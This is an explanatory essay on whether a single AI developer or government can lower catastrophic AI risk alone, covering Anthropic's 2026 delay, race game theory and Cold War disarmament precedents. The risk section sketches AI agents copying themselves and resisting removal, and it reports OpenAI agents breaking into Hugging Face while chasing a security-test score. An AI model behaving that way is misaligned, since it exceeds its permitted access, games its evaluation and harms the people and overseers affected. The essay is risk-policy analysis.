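# Can one company or government reduce catastrophic AI risk by acting alone?

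## What acting alone means, and which risks are at stake

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future. Much of that risk depends on what happens inside a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies compete for customers and staff, and their governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, also compete. Anyone in a company or a government who wants to lower the risk may therefore have to act while rivals carry on as before.

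Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made such a choice in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks (The Free Press Journal, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*).

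For a delay like this to make the world safer by itself, several conditions would have to hold. Anthropic would have to spend the time on work that makes the model safer and that it would otherwise have skipped. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to such work, including security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). It would also have to be true that no rival with weaker safeguards reached the same capability first, or that being first mattered little. Any business and influence Anthropic gave up would have to go to someone no more dangerous than Anthropic. Even if some of these conditions failed, the delay might still make the world safer if it led other developers to delay too.

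### Who acts, and at what level

A unilateral step is one an actor takes without an agreement that others will do the same. A measure is any policy or organisational step meant to lower risk. Five kinds of actor can take measures unilaterally, and each leaves a different group free to continue as before.

| Actor | A step it can take alone | Whom the step binds | Who remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
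| Employee | Resigning, or warning the public | The employee | The employer and all its rivals |
| Company | Delaying a model | The company's own staff | Other companies |
| State within a country | A state AI safety law | Developers within the state's legal reach | Developers outside it |
| Country | A national law, or limits on chip exports | Companies under its jurisdiction | Other countries |
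| Bloc, such as the European Union | A common law for its members | Companies that operate or sell there | Countries outside the bloc |

Employees have the least formal power of the five, but they can pressure those who have more. The Hill describes a letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that, without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns publicly.

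An act can be unilateral at one level and coordinated at another. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a US law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 for the largest developers. It would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic that goes into training) and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. If Congress passed it, no American company of that size would bear the burden of caution alone, because its domestic rivals would have the same duties. But the United States would be acting alone, since the law would not bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in America.

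Companies cannot always get the same result by agreeing among themselves. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as conceding that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wants developers in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards, which would be joint action among those countries but unilateral action towards all others.

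In a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told frontier developers that coordinated efforts to pace development were likely the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026), which implies that their own laws are not enough.

### The four risks

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out to map the dangers of powerful AI, and Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* picks out three of his scenarios: AI systems seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. War between states makes a fourth. The four risks, with a scenario for each, are:

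- Loss of control of AI systems, where people can no longer correct or shut down what they have built. Software agents copy themselves onto computers around the world, resist removal, and take over the systems on which people depend for food, power and defence.
- Misuse by people, where someone uses AI to do mass harm on purpose. A small group with little training in biology follows a model's guidance and releases an engineered virus that kills millions.
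- Concentration of power in few hands, where a company, government or faction uses AI to escape every check on it. A ruling party replaces the soldiers and officials who might disobey with AI systems that never do, and no later generation can remove it.
- War between states, where competition over AI or the use of AI weapons sets off a conflict. One government comes to believe that a rival's AI will soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, bombs the rival's data centres, and the exchange turns nuclear.

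These scenarios lie well beyond anything that has happened. The closest event to the first came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to score well on a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express, Amodei warned afterwards that within six to twelve months more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would fall far short of mass death or a lasting loss of control. The evidence on war is mostly argument about what the technology would allow. In an interview with Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said he expected very powerful AI to help states control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence.

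*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also lists serious economic disruption among the risks. Mass unemployment would be a grave harm but not a catastrophe in the sense used above, so it counts only where it contributes to one of the four catastrophic risks, for example by leaving most people with no economic leverage over those who own the AI.

A single measure can push these risks in opposite directions. When fewer people hold a powerful model, fewer can misuse it, but those who do hold it have more power over everyone else. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spreads power but also gives the model to people who want to do harm. Developers split over this in the summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison describes an open letter in defence of open-weight models that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei responded that he worried about cyberattacks,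 biological attacks and authoritarian governments, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Two people could agree on all the facts about such a model and still disagree about releasing it, because they differ on whether a lone attacker or a monopolist is the greater danger.

Slowing down can likewise reduce some risks and increase others. If American developers slow down, they have more time to learn how to control their systems, but their lead time over the next country shrinks. Amodei holds that building too fast is reckless, but that not building may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. It is harder to tell how a smaller lead would affect the risk of war. It might reassure a government that feared permanent inferiority, or it might persuade both sides that the contest was still undecided and worth fighting over.

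### The collective-action problem

A developer that moves faster gains revenue, recruits and influence, and keeps most of that gain. If its haste helps cause a catastrophe, everyone suffers the loss. A cautious developer bears the whole burden of its caution but shares the benefit with the rest of the world.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five equal developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by rushing. A developer that slows down alone loses its place in the market and lowers the chance from ten per cent to eight. If all five slowed down, none would lose ground to the others and the chance would fall to zero. Each may prefer that outcome and still be better off rushing, whatever the others do. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem.

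Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Formal models of AI races support the comparison only under certain assumptions. One reason to doubt it is that, unlike a factory owner who can live upwind of the smoke, a developer's staff would suffer an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, so they have some reason to be careful even if nobody joins them.

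Governments face the same incentives. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times treated it as an attempt to curb China's development (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Many of the people who build frontier models think they are caught in this problem. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing, but they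 did not ask for a pause.

The first-day list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Fortune (2026) put the total above 1,200 a day later, and Willison gives 1,324. The signatories' seniority matters more than their number. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they include Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. These people help set the pace of AI development, and they endorsed the claim that competition constrains them.

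The signatories held quite different views. In comments reported by The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, writing in a comment quoted by Axios that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

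The statement is good evidence of how the signers see their position, but weaker evidence that they are right about it. The signers were self-selected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. A company also benefits from the belief that no one can slow down alone, because it excuses the company from trying. Amodei signed in July and delayed a model in November, so the pressure leaves at least some room for delay.

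### Two questions about any unilateral step

Arguments about acting alone often fail to separate two questions: whether the step lowers risk if nobody follows, and whether it makes others more likely to follow.

Anthropic has been pessimistic about one company slowing the whole field by acting alone. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries. The case for acting anyway rests on influencing other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice spreads because staff and customers reward it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always take more interest in that practice afterward.

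That claim comes from someone with a stake in it, and he offers no figures. He also admits that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead induces others to copy its speed as well as its safeguards, which is a bad trade for anyone who thinks the safeguards are inadequate.

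In at least one case, a rival followed a company that acted alone. In September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mowshowitz welcomed both commitments but later judged that neither company was delivering the full access it had promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. It is less certain how far OpenAI has matched Anthropic in practice.

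Some objections apply to only one of the two questions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date or the new one. If the company uses the extra weeks to improve its security, that work protects the model whether or not outsiders can confirm the dates. But a rival has little reason to slow down in return if it can't tell whether Anthropic has slowed down.

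A four-risk account keeps the two questions separate. It has eight entries, giving a measure's effect on each of the four risks if rivals follow and if they do not. Each entry states whether the risk falls, rises, or changes little, or that the evidence does not settle the matter.

Suppose a country forbids its companies to train any model larger than today's. If every other country did the same, the risks of losing control of AI and of war over it would probably fall, new opportunities for misuse would appear more slowly, and power would stay roughly where it is now. If no other country did, the most capable systems would come from abroad, perhaps somewhat later, and their makers would have fewer competitors. The risk of losing control might then change little, power would probably become more concentrated, and the effect on the risk of war would depend on how the country reacted to falling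 behind. Any judgement of the ban therefore depends heavily on how likely other countries are to follow.

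## How rivals respond when one side holds back

When a developer or a country holds back, its rivals can press on and take the customers or military advantage it has given up, or they can slow down too because they face less pressure to keep up. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to work out which response to expect. Their models leave out most of what happens inside real companies and governments and are not forecasts, but they show the assumptions under which rivals match restraint and those under which they exploit it.

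### Why a race wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each precaution therefore makes a disaster less likely if the team wins, but also makes the team less likely to win.

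A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The extra risk of disaster matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

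This is why more teams make the race more dangerous. With more rivals, a team is more likely to lose no matter what it does, so it gives up less by being careless, while the benefit of getting slightly ahead stays the same.

The effect of information is less intuitive. For maximum enmity (e = 1) and a fairly wide spread of capabilities (μ = 2), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
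|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one level of safety for every race it might be in. With only two teams, the advantage in the few close races doesn't justify being reckless in all of them. Once a team learns its own capability, it takes risks with safety if it finds that it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because at that level the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake. If the second team is close behind, the leader therefore takes almost no precautions.

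However, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, since the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk in the model. The model assumes that each team makes one decision in a single race, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and can react to each other between releases.

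### Leaders, laggards and cheaper safety

A country's willingness to take risks may also depend on whether it is ahead or behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a self-described preliminary working paper, models two states racing for a technology that would give one of them a decisive military or political advantage.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, it has some chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it chooses how capable a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest. Deploying at the limit carries a probability δ₀ of disaster, while deploying one step below it carries a smaller probability, δ₁, because the state understands the weaker version better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy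 it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to both sides. Since e is less than 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing and so expects a loss of e/2. If deploying the weaker version now would win the contest with probability p, doing so cuts a state's expected loss from the contest by p × e/2 but adds a δ₁ chance of disaster. The state will therefore deploy early if p × e is greater than 2δ₁. With δ₁ at 1% and enmity (e) at 0.3, it deploys early if the weaker version has more than about a 7% chance of winning the contest.

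A laggard at level 1 is worse off because the weaker version is already the limit of its knowledge, so deploying it carries the higher risk, δ₀. If the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, or can tolerate losing, it waits. If it badly wants to avoid losing and the weaker version has a fair chance of working, it deploys, and the leader may then deploy a riskier version to finish first. In that situation, the danger falls when the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. With a less hostile or less capable laggard, the danger rises as the gap closes. So a leader that slows down and lets its rival catch up might reduce the danger from a desperate rival, or might prompt one that had given up to compete.

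Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one of their examples, two states have little enmity and one starts ahead. When the strongest available version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both deploy the weaker version if they draw level. Below about 17%, both deploy their strongest version at every stage. If researchers cut the danger of the strongest version from 21% to 16%, the overall chance of disaster in this example would rise from about 4% to about 17%, because the states would start deploying the strongest version, which they had previously avoided.

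This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each risk becomes smaller. It does not always cancel the gain in safety. Once the states are deploying their strongest versions at every stage, they cannot become more reckless, so every further improvement in safety helps. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help them than to backfire. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies rather than states and finds a milder effect. When safety research becomes more productive, the companies race faster, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

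### Why firms keep racing at an expected loss

The models discussed so far assume that every competitor wants to win. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask what firms do when even the winner can expect to lose more than it gains. Their firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

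They find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms in the market is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

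As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 50%. Building AGI then has an expected value of 50 − 75 = −25, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 75, while one that joins with an even chance of beating the rival expects to lose only 50. Joining is still the better choice if it raises the chance of a catastrophe by less than 12.5 percentage points.

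The argument works only if the firm's absence would hardly change the danger. A company that assumes the catastrophe would happen anyway is making a factual claim about its rivals, and that claim may be wrong.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the first to reach AGI takes control of it and the second gets none. It describes a "suicide region" of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the potential damage increases. The paper offers well-designed legal liability as one remedy, since it can change a firm's own incentives and deter unsafe deployment in advance.

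### When a promise of caution slows the others

According to the University of Chicago account, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A commitment is credible when the company would lose a great deal by breaking it or could not break it at all.

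The model of Armstrong and colleagues can show why a public commitment to safety might work, and why it is so hard to make credible. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team instead publicly binds itself to complete safety before the other chooses, the other has a comfortable advantage, so it has less reason to cut corners and more to lose from causing a disaster itself. Its best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to 12%. Both teams' expected payoffs rise from 0.25, to 0.33 for the cautious team and 0.54 for its rival.

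So both gain, although the rival gains more. But once the rival has relaxed, the cautious team could raise its own payoff further, from 0.33 to about 0.43, by quietly cutting its safety from 1 to 0.7. The rival can foresee this, so it has no reason to relax unless something stops the cautious team from breaking its promise.

Rivals may also respond much less than this. Gan models three AI companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research into stronger models. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and the sooner a company reaches highly advanced AI, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize. In his starting scenario, all three spend half of their computing power on research into stronger models, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. He took the 75% from another group's scenario as an assumption, not an estimate. If a common rule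 cut this research at all three to almost nothing, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If only one company cut its research to that level, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance would fall to 57%. One company acting alone would thus achieve about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

Rivals will not necessarily slow down when one company does. If one of several companies eases off slightly, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But they are also closer to an even contest with the rest of the field, where a little extra speed improves their odds more. Gan shows that the incentive to slow down is stronger only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each company would keep without winning, where N is the number of companies. With two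 companies, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times. By this reckoning, slight restraint gets a worse response from several rivals than from one.

### A two-firm example

Whether a rival matches restraint or exploits it can depend on a single number. In a simple example, firms A and B are evenly matched, and the winner gets a prize worth 100, but a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 40% if both race and 10% if both hold back. If only one races, it is still 35%, because most of the danger comes from whichever firm is furthest ahead.

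Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100. If both race, they have a 60% chance of surviving and an even chance of winning if they do, so each expects 0.6 × 50 = 30. If both hold back, the chance of survival rises to 90%, and each expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. Now suppose A holds back first and B can see it. If B keeps racing, it has a 65% chance of surviving and a 60% chance of winning if it does, so it expects 0.65 × 60 = 39. B holds back too, because matching A gives it 45.

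Change one parameter. Suppose a firm that races alone wins 80% of the time instead of 60%.

| | Racing alone wins 60% of the time | Racing alone wins 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| B's payoff if it matches A | 45 | 45 |
| B's payoff if it keeps racing | 39 | 52 |
| What B does | Holds back | Races |
| A's payoff | 45 | 13 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 35% |

In the right-hand column, B exploits A's restraint. A ends up with 13 instead of the 30 it would have had by racing. Even so, the chance of a catastrophe is five percentage points lower than if both had raced. That small benefit assumes the two firms are equally careful. If A was more careful and had been ahead, its restraint could give the lead to B, whose systems are more dangerous, and increase the risk.

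B switches from matching to exploiting when its chance of winning alone passes about 69%. In practice, that chance depends on how long B's head start is and how much it is worth. A head start is worth a lot if customers rarely change supplier, or if AI systems speed up research on their successors, so that a small lead grows. It is worth less if the firm that is behind can quickly copy the leader. In a contest between states, its value depends on whether a few months' advantage would bring lasting military superiority or only temporarily better weapons.

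No one has measured how much a head start is worth in AI. To fit his scenario, Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, B would need a head start of nearly eleven months before it preferred to exploit A. A six-week delay, such as Anthropic's in November, would shift an even contest only to about 53 to 47 in the rival's favor. If a head start is worth much more than Gan assumes, even short delays become risky for the firm that makes them.

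A head start can also leave a firm worse off. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay deploying a new AI system to learn from a rival's experience with it. They find that a race to the bottom is more likely when rivals build on similar technology. A firm that expects to learn from others' mistakes may wait even if no one promises it anything.

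### When rivals can watch and answer each other

Real firms can slow down, see what happens, and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and public preparedness, rises at a constant rate g. Whenever the more capable firm's system is above that threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

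In the model, the outcome depends on the hazard rate, a single measure of how dangerous the race is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slower pace, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader that has just reached the safety threshold gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Between the two limits, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

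One example falls in this middle range, with limits of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9. The leader slows to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both remain safe indefinitely. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. Even this small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

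These results differ from those of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which finds that more danger widens the race. The difference comes from what the firms stand to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits throughout, and a disaster would end those profits. In the other model, whoever comes second gets nothing worth protecting. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain among companies that all have healthy businesses than between parties who believe that second place means ruin. It also requires them to believe in the danger, because a firm that thinks the risk is low will act accordingly, however high it really is.

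Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a period L, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, if the hazard never climbs too high, the firms can sustain a slower pace only when L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because the two results concern different knowledge. A team in a single race has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, whereas a firm in a continuing relationship has a reason to keep its word if it knows its rival has done so. Letting outsiders confirm how fast a company is moving, without publishing how capable its models are, might preserve some of the incentive to cooperate while giving rivals less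 reason to cut corners. That could be difficult, since evidence about either speed or capability tends to reveal the other.

### Biological weapons, 1969

States have sometimes taken real steps to disarm before their rivals did. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action.

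The United States gave up little military power by renouncing biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and commanders could not rely on germs, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the wrong people. Biological weapons are also cheap, so a rich country with a nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring them.

A treaty followed. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, but until 1971 the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its depositaries. It had no provision for routine inspections.

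In the same years the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

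Moscow publicly matched American restraint while secretly exploiting it. The Soviet biological weapons programme had existed for decades before Nixon's decision and might have grown without it. But without inspections, neither side could prove its claims to the other. The United States had in fact stopped, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former facilities in 1991.

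The US renunciation of biological weapons still made a treaty possible, and the treaty helped make them something governments deny having. The United States also lost little by being deceived, because its security had never depended on these weapons.

### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. He had telephoned Mikhail Gorbachev beforehand and invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but did not wait for its agreement. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. By May 1992 the tactical warheads stationed in the other former Soviet republics had been moved to Russia.

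By September 1991, these short-range nuclear weapons had lost most of their purpose. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved that July, and American short-range missiles in Germany could now reach little except countries that were no longer enemies. After the failed coup in Moscow in August, both governments also worried about who would control thousands of small, portable warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. Gorbachev therefore had his own reasons to withdraw them, and Bush's announcement let him do so without appearing to surrender.

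There was no treaty and there were no inspections. This mattered less than in the biological case, since a few hidden artillery shells would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of long-range missiles. But it did allow later disputes, with American officials complaining that Russia had not done everything it promised. Analysts outside Russia believe it still has between one and two thousand shorter-range warheads.

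In the terms of the two-firm example, both cases began with a head start worth very little. But in 1991 the weapons were a liability to both owners, and both knew it. In 1969 the American government thought biological weapons were nearly useless, and the Soviet government evidently did not. A country that gives something up because it sees little military value in it cannot assume that its rival agrees.

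These two cases are not a fair sample of what happens when a state moves first. Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

### How far the precedents carry over to AI

The greatest difference is that Nixon and Bush gave up weapons their own governments had largely stopped wanting, while frontier AI brings in revenue and may bring military power. A developer that slows down gives its rivals an opportunity they very much want, and both the models and the 1969 case suggest that at least some of them will take it.

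The logic of 1991 might still apply to particular systems. A model that its developer cannot reliably control is a liability to its owner, much as a warhead in a collapsing state was. If two rivals both thought this about the same kind of system, each would have a reason to hold back regardless of what the other did, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-hazard case. But by the time they had convincing evidence, they might already have built the system.

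A complete halt in AI training would be easier to verify than a ban on germ research, because large data centres use so much electricity and so many chips that outsiders can find them. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, or whether engineers have found a way to get more capability from the same hardware. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, posed a similar problem because harmless and harmful work used similar laboratories. A rival that suspected hidden progress would have the same trouble trusting a genuine slowdown as Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, had believing that the United States had ended its own germ weapons programme.

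Rivals learn little about a company's or government's intentions from a step that requires no sacrifice. A step that requires a large sacrifice is more convincing, but it also gives rivals more to exploit. An AI company can reverse a slowdown within days, whereas a country that has destroyed its weapons stockpile needs years to replace it. A slowdown is therefore less risky to try, but also less persuasive as a commitment.

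The number of parties also matters. In 1969 and 1991, Washington was dealing mainly with one government, which could order its own laboratories and armed forces to stop. Several companies in at least two countries now build frontier models, and a promise from one of them does not bind the rest. The hostile American and Chinese reactions to Amodei's call for slower progress suggest that relations between the leading states are also worse than in autumn 1991, when the Cold War was ending. More enmity did not make the race safer in any version of the model that Stafford and colleagues tested.

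## How to judge a measure that lowers one risk and raises another

Even an actor that could predict its rivals' response might not know whether a step would make the world safer, because the step could lower one risk and raise another. Regulators of medicines, food and pollution have faced this problem for decades. In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener use "target risk" for the danger a regulator sets out to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger that grows as a result.

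They distinguish four cases, based on whether the added risk involves the same kind of harm as the reduced one and whether it affects the same people. In a risk offset, both the harm and the people are the same. For example, a careful developer delays a model for fear of losing control of it, and a careless rival loses control of a similar one. In a risk substitution, the same people face a different harm, as when limits on who may use a model make misuse rarer but leave a few companies with more power. A risk transfer shifts the same kind of harm to other people, and a risk transformation exposes other people to a different harm. These last two cases matter less for catastrophes that would reach almost everyone.

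Graham and Wiener recommend looking for "risk-superior" measures, which lower both risks, but these are not always available. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists human enhancement as a way to reduce the danger from AI far more capable than people, but notes that enhanced humans might build an unsafe system. When a measure could both lower and raise risk, an actor needs at least a rough idea of how large each effect is.

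### Adding up several risks

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control is 10%, from misuse 6%, and from concentration of power 5%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out war to keep the example short. If the three risks are independent, meaning that whether one catastrophe happens has no bearing on the others, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each:

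(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.804

The total risk is therefore 19.6%. Now suppose a government allows only a few licensed companies to train the most capable models. This cuts the risk of losing control to 7% but raises the risk from concentrated power to 9%. The chance of avoiding all three becomes 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.91 = 0.796, so the total risk rises to 20.4%.

The licensing rule would leave total risk unchanged if it raised the risk from concentrated power to about 8.1%. This figure doesn't depend on the risk of misuse, because the rule leaves that risk unchanged and the same 0.94 appears on both sides of the comparison. An error of one percentage point in a single estimate is therefore enough to change whether the rule lowers or raises total risk.

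Whether the licensing rule lowers the total risk also depends on how much the risks overlap. A reckless race or a weak government could make all three catastrophes more likely in the same futures. If the two less likely catastrophes happened only in futures where the most likely one also happened, the total risk would equal the largest single risk, and the rule would lower it from 10% to 9%. If instead any one catastrophe ruled out the others, perhaps by leaving nobody to cause them, the risks would add up, and the rule would raise the total from 21% to 22%.

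One risk can also increase another. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that severe misuse could destabilise society and make other catastrophes more likely. If so, a measure against misuse has a second benefit that the formula leaves out. Their four categories are malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AI. Multiplying these together as if they were four separate catastrophes would be a mistake, because a race is a cause of catastrophes and some of its effects would be counted again under rogue AI.

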